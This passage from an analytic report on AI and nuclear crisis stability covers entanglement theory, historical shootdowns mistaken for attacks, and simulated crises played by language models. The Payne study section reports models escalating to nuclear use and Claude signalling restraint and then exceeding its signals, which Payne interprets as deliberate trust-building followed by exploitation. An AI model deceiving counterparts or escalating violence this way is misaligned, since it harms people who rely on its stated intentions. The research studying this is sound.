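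Acton thinks the attacked state would be less likely to use nuclear weapons than to threaten their use, disperse its missiles or strike targets deeper inside enemy territory. But any of these three steps could provoke a further response.

### Extending the mechanisms to shared AI

Acton describes systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces, whereas a dual-use model is shared by civilians and the armed forces. A raid on a commercial data centre would threaten a nuclear deterrent only if the centre also supported nuclear operations. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that Britain, China, France and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. These statements leave room for less direct uses, such as summarising intelligence for a leader. The sequences above come from Acton's published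 work, and the following paragraphs extend them to AI models and data centres by inference.

Crisis instability might arise when an army's planners rely on a general-purpose model that runs in a commercial data centre. If the enemy bombs the centre to damage the economy, the army's leaders might see their picture of the battlefield deteriorate, conclude that the enemy is blinding them before an offensive, and attack first while they can still coordinate their forces. This is plausible if the planners work badly without the model and have no backup.

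The comparison with losing a nuclear deterrent fails because an army that loses a planning tool still has its weapons, and its officers can plan without a model, though more slowly. A prepared army could also run a copy of the model elsewhere. Switching to a different company's model would take longer, as the Pentagon's months-long move away from Claude shows.

The idea of misinterpreted warning applies better to shared AI models. Acton and colleagues have already pointed out that a state may find foreign code in a command system and mistake an intelligence-gathering tool for one designed to destroy the system. Running command functions in a commercial data centre creates more ways to make this mistake. An intelligence service might break into servers to steal business secrets or copy a valuable model when those servers also help officers to rank targets. The defender might then conclude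 that its command functions were under attack. An ordinary outage during a crisis, or a model's unexpected refusal of a task, could lead to the same error.

This version applies even if the model can be replaced, because the defender only has to misjudge what the intruder wants. That is easy when civilian and military use are hard to tell apart. But an intrusion into a data centre is weaker evidence of a coming war than an attack on a warning satellite, because criminals and spies routinely break into commercial computers, while few people have a peacetime reason to blind a satellite that watches for missile launches. A physical strike on a data centre is harder to dismiss, though it may also be aimed at the civilian economy, a possibility governments have had to consider since Iran attacked Amazon data centres in 2026.

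The damage-limitation window could reappear if a state relied on AI to find enemy missile launchers. Horowitz describes how algorithms could combine data from drones and other sensors to track mobile launchers almost in real time. If that work depended on a few data centres, a threat to them could create pressure to strike while the launchers' positions were still known. Horowitz doubts that such tracking would make a disarming strike practical. The attacker would have to follow many launchers at once across a large country while the enemy tried to hide them, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved.

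His doubts reduce the danger only if leaders share them. Acton's preface applies here too, since a leader who overrates a model may believe in a window that does not exist. But most command functions involve no such window. For example, a staff that uses a model to write supply plans has little reason to start a war because it may soon lose access to the model.

### The 2026 roundtable on strategic stability

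A 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* examined how new technologies affect strategic stability, a term close in meaning to crisis stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, its introduction, describes the contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. It also repeats the concern that a state could mistake an attack on a system's conventional functions for one on its nuclear functions, especially early in a war.

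The introduction also warns that AI systems trained on classified material may produce different assessments from systems trained on public material, and that there have been few nuclear crises for either kind to learn from. An army that uses a civilian model alongside a version adapted to secret data could therefore get conflicting assessments, with little evidence about which to trust. But the introduction also suggests that good AI tools could help leaders pick out real signals during a crisis, and it notes that cyber weapons, satellite intelligence and hypersonic missiles in the war in Ukraine have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation.

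Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. He says AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders who fear losing before they can think might let field commanders launch nuclear weapons. But he says software that recognised a missile launch sooner could also give leaders more time. Armed forces also have reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to software, because they want their systems to work and their leaders to keep control.

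His own theory is that the risk depends on trust and on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and later about as much as it deserves. He expects the early period to be the most dangerous. He also expects states that are confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, while more vulnerable states, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation tempting.

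This forecast is reasonable but applies only indirectly to shared models, because Horowitz limits his analysis to algorithms designed for a specific task, such as detecting missile launches. A general-purpose model can spread through planning and intelligence offices without any government deciding to connect it to nuclear forces. Horowitz acknowledges one exception to his more reassuring arguments, that mixed command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war.

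### When acting first pays

The 80% and 20% thresholds for attacking a suspected military site follow from a general rule, which also applies to a government that fears an attack. Let W be the loss from starting a needless war, and L the extra loss from waiting if an attack is coming. If the government believes that the probability of attack is p, its expected loss is (1 − p) × W from acting and p × L from waiting. Leaving aside losses that are the same either way, acting first pays when:

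p > W / (W + L)

Suppose that W is 100 and L is 50. The threshold is 100/150, or about 67%. A government that puts the probability of attack at 30% should wait, because its expected loss is 15 from waiting and 70 from acting. Now suppose that the enemy starts to destroy the government's command system, which raises L, the loss from waiting when the attack is real, from 50 to 300. The threshold falls to 100/400, or 25%. The expected loss from acting is still 70, but the expected loss from waiting is now 90. The government switches from waiting to acting, although it still puts the probability of attack at 30%.

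Acton's mechanisms fit this formula, although he does not use it. A misinterpreted warning raises p because the government now believes an attack is likely. A closing damage-limitation window raises L. Crisis instability can raise both, because a state whose nuclear forces seem to be under attack expects more attacks and thinks it will be less able to answer them.

L is highest while the window is closing. Before the enemy threatens the satellites, a government can wait and still find the missiles next week. Once the satellites are gone, acting early no longer helps. The most dangerous period is therefore in between, and a threat to the system may be enough to begin it. Confidence in a second strike, by contrast, keeps L small, which is one way to understand Horowitz's forecast.

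Low stakes do not by themselves make a state less likely to act first, though they do limit the harm if it acts on a mistake. If a state stood to lose only a planning tool, L would be much smaller than in a nuclear crisis, but W may be smaller too, because acting first could mean a cyberattack or a limited raid. The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to L, so with W at 20 and L at 10 it is still 67%.

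### Kroenig and Massa's objection

*Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) rejects the idea that entanglement creates a significant risk of nuclear war. Kroenig and Massa argue that the theory relies on "use it or lose it", the claim that a state will fire its nuclear weapons if it fears losing them, and they call this a false dilemma. A state in that position can negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional weapons or launch a cyberattack. It can also protect its forces by sending submarines to sea or putting bombers on alert. A nuclear attack on an opponent that can retaliate is usually worse than all of these options, because it invites the attack the state was trying to avoid.

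Kroenig and Massa dispute all three quantities in the decision rule, above all L, although they don't use the rule themselves. If striking first cannot disarm the enemy, it saves very little, and L is close to zero. They also think W is enormous, because a needless nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. If W is 1,000 and L is 50, the threshold is about 95%. They consider p small in most of the cases other scholars describe. For example, North Korea's leader would have little reason to think that an American bomber flight near his border was the start of a disarming strike.

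They also give the example of a bomber that can carry either kind of warhead. If it flies at 1,000 kilometres per hour and comes into view 100 kilometres away, the defender has six minutes to confirm what it has seen, inform its leaders, reach a decision and launch. A state that cannot do this in time has no chance to use its weapons before it loses them.

The historical record also seems to support them. In the Korean War the United States flew conventional raids with nuclear-capable bombers while its leaders made nuclear threats, and the Soviet Union did not respond with nuclear weapons. In 1991 the American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's command system, but Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. In 1999 India bombed Pakistani forces with Mirage 2000 aircraft, the mainstay of its airborne nuclear force, and the conflict stayed conventional and limited.

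Kroenig and Massa see benefits in entanglement. It gives an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder, and fear of escalation may persuade an enemy to leave shared systems alone. The same could be true of a data centre that serves both civilians and an army. But that protection is unreliable, since an attacker may not know what the centre does, or may want to hit it because of its civilian customers.

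### The steps short of nuclear war

Their logic is persuasive against a deliberate nuclear attack on a well-armed opponent, but much less so against the smaller steps that Acton thinks more likely. Kroenig and Massa list alerts, veiled nuclear threats and moving submarines as sensible alternatives to a nuclear strike, but an adversary may mistake these steps for preparations to attack. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, Press likewise traces instability to the risky steps that states may take to protect their arsenals.

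The decision rule shows why such steps are tempting. Suppose that dispersing missiles needlessly causes a loss of 5, and failing to disperse them before a real attack causes a loss of 50. The threshold is 5/55, or about 9%, so a government that sees a 10% chance of attack should disperse its missiles. Its rival initially sees a 20% chance that this government will attack. The rival believes that the government would disperse its missiles in 80% of cases if it meant to attack and in 40% if it only wanted to protect them. By Bayes' rule, seeing the missiles move raises the rival's estimate to 33%. If the rival would lose so much by waiting that its own threshold is 25%, it now has a reason to strike, even though both governments reasoned sensibly from what they knew and neither wanted a war.

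The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. A rival with a threshold of 67%, for instance, would not strike at 33%. But the example shows that escalation does not require irrational leaders, whom Kroenig and Massa dismiss as people who might launch a nuclear attack for any reason. A leader can weigh the options correctly and still start a war because of a wrong belief about the other side.

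Kroenig and Massa's historical cases also test only part of Acton's theory. Most involve aircraft and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, while his theory mainly concerns the systems that warn leaders and carry their orders. Iraq did lose its command system, but it had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a case in which dual-capable weapons could plausibly have disarmed an opponent. They also accept that the risk of accidents is plausible and may deserve more study.

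A short record without a disaster is weak evidence about the probability of a rare event. If ten comparable and independent crises had passed without escalation, the true risk could still be as high as 26% per crisis at the usual 95% confidence level. The actual crises differed greatly, so their record supports even less confidence than this calculation suggests.

Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that they could disable the enemy's nuclear command system by cyberattack, that the enemy could disable theirs, both, or neither. Most teams played two scenarios. In the more violent one,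 the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

The result supports Kroenig and Massa's main point. Fear that their own command system was vulnerable gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. But it did encourage them to give launch authority to lower commanders or rely on automated launch, which could lead to an accident. The more serious danger came from teams that could attack the enemy's command system, because overconfidence in that ability encouraged them to plan aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

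The game could not show a spiral, because the teams made one set of decisions in each scenario and faced no live opponent. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. If the finding carries over to AI, a government that thinks its model has given it a temporary advantage over an enemy may be more dangerous than one that fears losing its own model.

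## Historical cases of civilian activity mistaken for military action

In three recorded cases, officers who had only minutes to identify an aircraft or rocket mistook a civilian one for a military threat. In 1983 Soviet air defence shot down a South Korean airliner, in 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible nuclear missile. Unlike the players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame, who knew that no real missiles would follow their decisions, these officers faced real consequences. The cases also differ from Kroenig and Massa's record of dual-capable weapons, which concerned military objects rather than civilian ones.

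### Korean Air Lines 007

The fullest evidence comes from the *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation* (1993) by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Its investigators used the airliner's flight recorders and the recordings of Soviet command centres, which Russia had given them. ICAO's council released the report without endorsing it, according to a British diplomatic telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), but the investigators found no contradictions between the recordings and the other data.

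Relations were already tense. ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014) recounts that Soviet intelligence was running Operation RYaN to collect evidence of plans for a nuclear attack. The Soviet pilot who fired on the airliner later recalled that American military aircraft had repeatedly entered Soviet airspace in the Far East that year.

The flight left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August with 269 people aboard. Its crew had left the autopilot holding a compass heading, or had switched it to the navigation system too late, and the aircraft drifted north for more than five hours. Around 16:00 universal time it passed an American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft circling off Kamchatka. ICAO found that the airliner's track and the RC-135's radio traffic resembled earlier intrusions, so Soviet air defence assumed that the approaching aircraft was the RC-135. When radar lost the airliner at 16:37,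 plotters drew its track curving south because earlier intruders had turned that way, although the airliner had not turned. Controllers then sent fighters after it.

The assumption that Flight 007 was a military aircraft grew stronger as it passed between Soviet commands. On the Kamchatka plots, the annotation meant "one unidentified aircraft". On Sakhalin, the next Soviet territory in the plane's path, it meant one military aircraft, although no pilot had yet seen the plane. The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007* points out that the plane flew higher and faster than any RC-135 the Soviets had observed, and that one officer remarked that it flew strangely straight.

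Some of the checks that followed could not have distinguished a Boeing 747 from an RC-135. Someone suggested that four vapour trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. The fighter's electronic query got no answer, but foreign aircraft, civilian or military, would not normally have answered a Soviet identification system. Controllers also believed the target had a cannon in its tail, so they ordered the fighters not to approach from directly behind. If that order kept the pilot from getting a better look, the belief that the aircraft was military made the mistake harder to discover.

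The aircraft's lights were a better sign that it was civilian, and senior commanders were told about them. At 18:17 an air defence officer suggested that the intruder might be a passenger aircraft. After some confusion, the command confirmed the order to destroy it, commenting that an aircraft without lights could not be carrying passengers. A minute later the pilot reported that the intruder's lights were on. When General Anatoly Kornukov heard this, he ordered the pilot to signal the aircraft and force it to land, according to the transcripts reproduced by ICAO.

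The fighter flashed its lights and fired its cannon, but the recordings contain no sign that the Korean crew noticed. Nobody called the airliner on the international distress frequency. The fighter pilot later said that changing frequency would have cut him off from his own controllers. The airliner then climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, which the Soviets took for evasion. At 18:22 the command again ordered it destroyed. ICAO concluded that time had become the main concern because the aircraft was about to leave Soviet airspace, and that the command centres did not try hard to resolve their remaining doubts. A missile hit the airliner at 18:26, nine minutes after the officer had first mentioned passengers.

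It is uncertain whether the pilot knew the aircraft was civilian. In interviews published in 1991, he said he had no idea that it was a passenger aircraft. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007* reports that he later told an American journalist he had known it was civilian. ICAO's finding about the RC-135 concerns the commanders, so it does not depend on what the pilot believed.

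Each government then misread, or misrepresented, the other's motive. Washington accused Moscow of knowingly killing civilians, but *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that American intercepts soon showed the Soviets had believed they were attacking a spy plane. Moscow called the flight a planned American intelligence operation. Martynov's (1992) review of Soviet archives, *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, shows that Soviet officials told other governments the aircraft had flown without lights, which their own pilot's report contradicted. The American countermeasures it describes were diplomatic and commercial. The United States halted talks on several agreements, refused to extend a transport agreement, and tried to isolate the Soviet airline Aeroflot.

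### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Minutes after the shooting began, Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport served both civilian and military aircraft, and the flight was late, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, so neither its origin nor the timetable was strong evidence that the plane was civilian.

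The Vincennes tracked aircraft with Aegis, the system Hickey cited in its later missile-defence role. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military's own inquiry, and in August the defence secretary approved the findings in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988). The table compares what the ship's data and the inquiry established with what the crew reported or what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced. The transponder entries come from Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* and the others from the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

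| | Data and findings | Crew reports or first official account |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Civilian signal throughout | Military signal with a code linked to Iran's F-14 fighters |
| Height | 10,000 feet and climbing | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving |
| Speed | 400 to 475 mph | More than 500 mph |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Outside it |

Aegis therefore had the right information, but the people using it formed a false picture. The Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to trust the system's data. The display design may still have mattered, since an accurate figure is of little use to an officer under fire who has to search for it or can easily confuse it with another aircraft's.

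The crew of a second American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The airliner had not answered several radio challenges, but this was weak evidence of an attack, since an airline crew might have missed the calls or not realised they were meant for them.

Captain Will Rogers had under four minutes to judge the contact while part of his command team was fighting the gunboats. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted one officer for passing him information without adequately verifying it. Crowe explained that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Rogers thus did not require proof that it was hostile before firing. The decision rule from the nuclear debate helps explain why, since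 a captain who expects to lose his ship if he waits too long will fire even when the probability of attack is fairly low.

The two missiles killed all 290 people aboard. President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret, and the two governments reached a settlement in 1996. Iran continued to call the attack reckless. After the Korean disaster, ICAO had already tightened its rules on intercepting civilian aircraft, effective November 1986, and it published further guidance in 1990.

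### The Norwegian research rocket

The 1995 case happened in a calm period, more than three years after the Soviet Union collapsed. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a Trident II, a nuclear missile launched from American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket was about the size of a Trident and used military-grade boosters, according to the Nuclear Museum in the United States. Its path also fit a plan of attack that Soviet officers had long feared. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* describes this scenario, in which a single warhead explodes high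 in the atmosphere and blinds Russia's radars before the main attack.

Norway's foreign ministry had warned embassies in Oslo about the launch in a letter on 21 December. It named the rocket, mentioned its four stages and gave the areas where each stage would fall. The ministry could give only a launch period of almost four weeks, because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions, and it said no reply was necessary. The radar crew did not know about the letter. Most accounts blame a clerical error in Russia, but officials may instead have received the letter and failed to notice that this rocket was much larger than the 607 that Norwegian scientists had launched since 1962. A reply would at least have confirmed that someone had received the letter.

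Russia put nuclear forces on alert, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to command them, according to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe. Yeltsin consulted his advisers while radar operators tracked the rocket, and within minutes they could see that it was not heading for Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned. Hours after the false alarm was over, unnamed Russian defence sources told the news agency Interfax that it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been a test of some kind, according to *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026).

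How close this incident came to war is hard to establish. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* says in its title that the world "narrowly avoided nuclear war". But there are no public Russian recordings like the Soviet tapes from 1983, and leaders who open a nuclear briefcase may be using it to follow events and consult one another. The alert shows that Russian leaders took the signal seriously, but not that Yeltsin was close to ordering a launch.

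### Why the shootings did not lead to wider wars

The correcting information got further in some cases than in others. In 1995 it never reached the radar crew. In 1988 the ship's computers had it, but the captain did not get it in a form he trusted. In 1983 the general learned that the aircraft's lights were on, but the command still chose to fire before the aircraft could escape. Better communication might therefore have helped the Russians and the Americans, but the Soviet commanders mainly needed to be willing to let an intruder go.

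The two mistaken shootdowns killed 559 civilians, but neither led to a wider war. In both cases, the side that fired had minutes to decide, while the other side had days to decide whether to widen the conflict. The United States could gather intercepts and consult its allies before it answered the Soviet Union, and it lost nothing by waiting. Iran did not have to respond within minutes either. The Norwegian rocket killed nobody but was potentially more dangerous, because the same leaders who might have misread it had to decide whether to retaliate before it landed.

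### The limits of inference from near misses

Historians know only some of the near misses, and often learn the details late. In November 1979 American computers reported a Soviet missile attack, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to telephone him when the warning turned out to be false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* first published important documents on this and other false alarms in 2012. The Soviet Union kept the Korean airliner's recorders secret for years. Armed forces have little reason to publicise a mistake that nobody outside noticed, and the owners of a misidentified object that wasn't attacked may never learn that anyone considered attacking it.

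Discovering hidden near misses would not change the upper limit on the yearly risk of war from a misreading. If there had been 30 misreadings instead of three, they would be ten times as common, but the upper limit on the chance of each one leading to war would be about 10% instead of 63%, by the same calculation that gave 26% for ten quiet crises. In either case, forty years without such a war would give an upper limit of about 7% a year, assuming a constant risk. Finding more near misses might still teach armed forces a good deal about how alarms start.

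The three cases also cannot show what share of misreadings end in an attack. They are famous because people died or nuclear forces went on alert, and nobody has counted the times an officer briefly suspected an airliner and then dropped the matter.

A larger limitation is that no misreading of this kind is known to have set off runaway escalation, so there is no failure to compare these cases with. Relations were hostile in 1983 and fairly good in 1995, yet both episodes ended without war, so they cannot show how much good relations help. They also cannot show whether the restraint came from sound procedures, slow politics or luck. They are much better evidence of how misidentifications happen than of what follows them.

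### What carries over to shared software

In 1983, a tentative military label came to be treated as certain, and the same could happen with AI. An analyst might mark a foreign data centre as "possibly military", and another office might pass on the label without the "possibly". Civilian systems near military activity also attract suspicion, as airliners did near an RC-135 and at an airport shared with the military. Commercial clouds that host government work create a similar association. A government can also hold accurate information that never reaches the person deciding, whether it is in a ship's computer or a cloud provider's usage records.

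An aircraft has a track, a speed, lights and a transponder, and even a badly handled interception offers several chances to notice a mistake. An officer's use of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may leave no sign that a foreign observer can see. This removes one source of danger, since no radar contact forces leaders to decide within minutes. But it also leaves observers without evidence to correct a mistake, so a false belief about how a rival uses AI could last for years and shape how leaders interpret the next outage or intrusion.

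Advance notice is harder to give too. Norway could describe a rocket launch because it was a single event with a place and a time, but an army that sends a model thousands of queries a day has no comparable event to announce. One correct identification would also have been enough to establish that Iran Air 655 was civilian, because it was an airliner for its whole flight, but it would not be enough for a data centre that serves both civilians and the military.

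The Vincennes case is also only a partial guide to errors that come from a state's own AI. The ship's recorders preserved a largely accurate account, which investigators could compare with what the crew believed. A language model can itself produce the false statement, as the 2026 report on a Chinese ship illustrates. An officer would then err by trusting the system's output, whereas the crew in 1988 erred by believing something that their ship's largely accurate data contradicted.

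## Simulated crises played by language models

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a real event such as the 1983 shootdown. Several researchers have put language models in charge of fictional countries. Their results show what the models choose under particular rules, and only some apply to a model that advises a human leader.

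### The 2024 experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created a world of eight fictional countries, some of which wanted to change the world order while others wanted to keep it. The same model ran all eight countries in each simulation. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human ratings that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

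The game lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Messages did not count towards the limit. The game started either at a quiet time, just after an invasion or just after a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times.

Each action scored −2 for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A country that opened peace talks, made a show of force and attacked a neighbour on the same day would score 30. In runs with the quiet start, GPT-3.5 had the highest average score of the four safety-trained models, 20.87, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear.

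A model with a higher average score can still take fewer violent actions. From the quiet start, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, yet GPT-4 took no violent action in its ten runs, while 2.6% of Llama's actions were violent and another 0.2% were nuclear. Llama's score was lower partly because it took only about a third as many actions. GPT-4-Base was far more dangerous than either, with 7% of its actions nuclear, but companies do not normally sell base models.

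Runs of the same model also differed. In some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps. Every group's average score was higher at the end than at the start, though most increases were not statistically significant. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

A fixed list of actions may push models towards choices they would not have suggested themselves. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let the models answer in their own words in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) read about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, then recommended a course of action to the American president. Each model went through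 20 simulations and gave 20 answers to the same prompt in each one.

Researchers used an automated measure to compare the meaning of all 190 pairs of answers in a simulation, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. They first tested the measure on altered versions of ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing its meaning gave 0.37. All five models scored far higher than synonyms or reordering would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

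In a second stage, an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models' answers then varied less, whether China called for calm or demanded more control over the territory. The researchers also turned off the models' random word choice and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the rewording produced more variation than random word choice had. Officers who described the same crisis in slightly different words could therefore get different advice.

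The measure does not show whether the differences were dangerous. For example, one answer might propose talks at the United Nations and another a call between defence ministers, even though both are cautious.

### Changing the settings

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that simple precautions could prevent much of this escalation and that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game using a small model, Mistral-7B, with the quiet start and the same 27 actions and 14 days. They ran each version ten times.

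One precaution was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. The other precautions added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
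| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any change, the countries took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions each per run, or about six in total across the ten runs. When instructed to think about de-escalation, they took none. Even so, scores rose during the game under every condition that Elbaum and Panter tracked day by day.

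The study used Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training. But the unmodified model's score of 6.37 was already below GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the original game, so the test may have been easier than intended. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that gave in to every demand would have scored well, though few armed forces would want a model that advised this.

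The experiment shows how much a user can change a model's behaviour without modifying the model. An instruction to de-escalate lowered the score, and an instruction to show resolve could presumably raise it just as easily, although Elbaum and Panter did not try one.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns across seven crisis scenarios.

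On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, declared what it intended to do (which Payne calls a signal), and then chose what it actually did. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed them on a numerical scale up to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The two sides moved at the same time, and a side won outright if it gained enough territory.

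The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four nuclear levels.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages fit 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7% is one case and 14% is two. Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of its two cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the game's random accident rule raised both to all-out war.

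Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, and 76% of games reached the level of strategic threats. All-out nuclear attacks were much less common, and at least 18 of the 21 games contained none.

Even the 95% for tactical use may be too high, because the published rates do not separate actual use from cases where a model went straight from conventional fighting to a strategic threat. Tactical use starts at 450 on Payne's scale and strategic threats at 850, so such a model would have passed 450 without using a nuclear weapon. Claude's zero is also compatible with a substantial underlying rate. If its 14 appearances were independent, the formula that gave an upper limit of 26% for ten quiet crises would give 19% here.

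No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation in the rules, which gave territory to the side that took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that tried to win therefore had a reason to escalate. People might have done the same under these rules, but Payne's games had no human players.

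### Deadlines, forecasts and signals

Nine of the games had no stated deadline and 12 did. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one. GPT-5.2's typical peak escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (beyond a strategic threat) with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

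Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about the survival of a regime, so some of the change may come from the scenarios rather than the time limits. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have expected far more restraint than it showed in the games with deadlines.

The other models made this mistake during play. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won the game.

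In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Eighty-five points is slightly more than the gap between nuclear posturing and a nuclear demonstration. The errors were larger when a model underestimated how far its opponent would escalate, averaging 135 points for GPT-5.2, 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. Overall, GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint and Gemini too little.

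Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini only 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals in 84% of cases at the lowest levels of violence, but exceeded them in 70% of cases between 200 and 500 on the scale and in 60% of cases above 500. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Sorting the cases by the action taken could produce some of the same pattern, though, because the more violent an action is, the more possible signals it exceeds.

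According to the paper's appendix on the decision process, neither side saw the other's current signal before choosing its own action, though another passage describes the signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the appendix is right, a signal could build a reputation but could not warn the other side of the move it accompanied.

Accidents caused misperception more directly. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more violent than the model had chosen. Only the side responsible knew that this was unintended, so the opponent had to guess at the intention from the action alone, as governments did after the shootdowns of the 1980s. At 10% per action, a game with 13 such actions would have about a 75% chance of at least one accident. Of the games played, 86% had at least one.

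Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that new models may behave differently. He has called for larger tournaments and for tests across model generations, and says some of this work has begun.

### Vals AI's test of military and civilian targets

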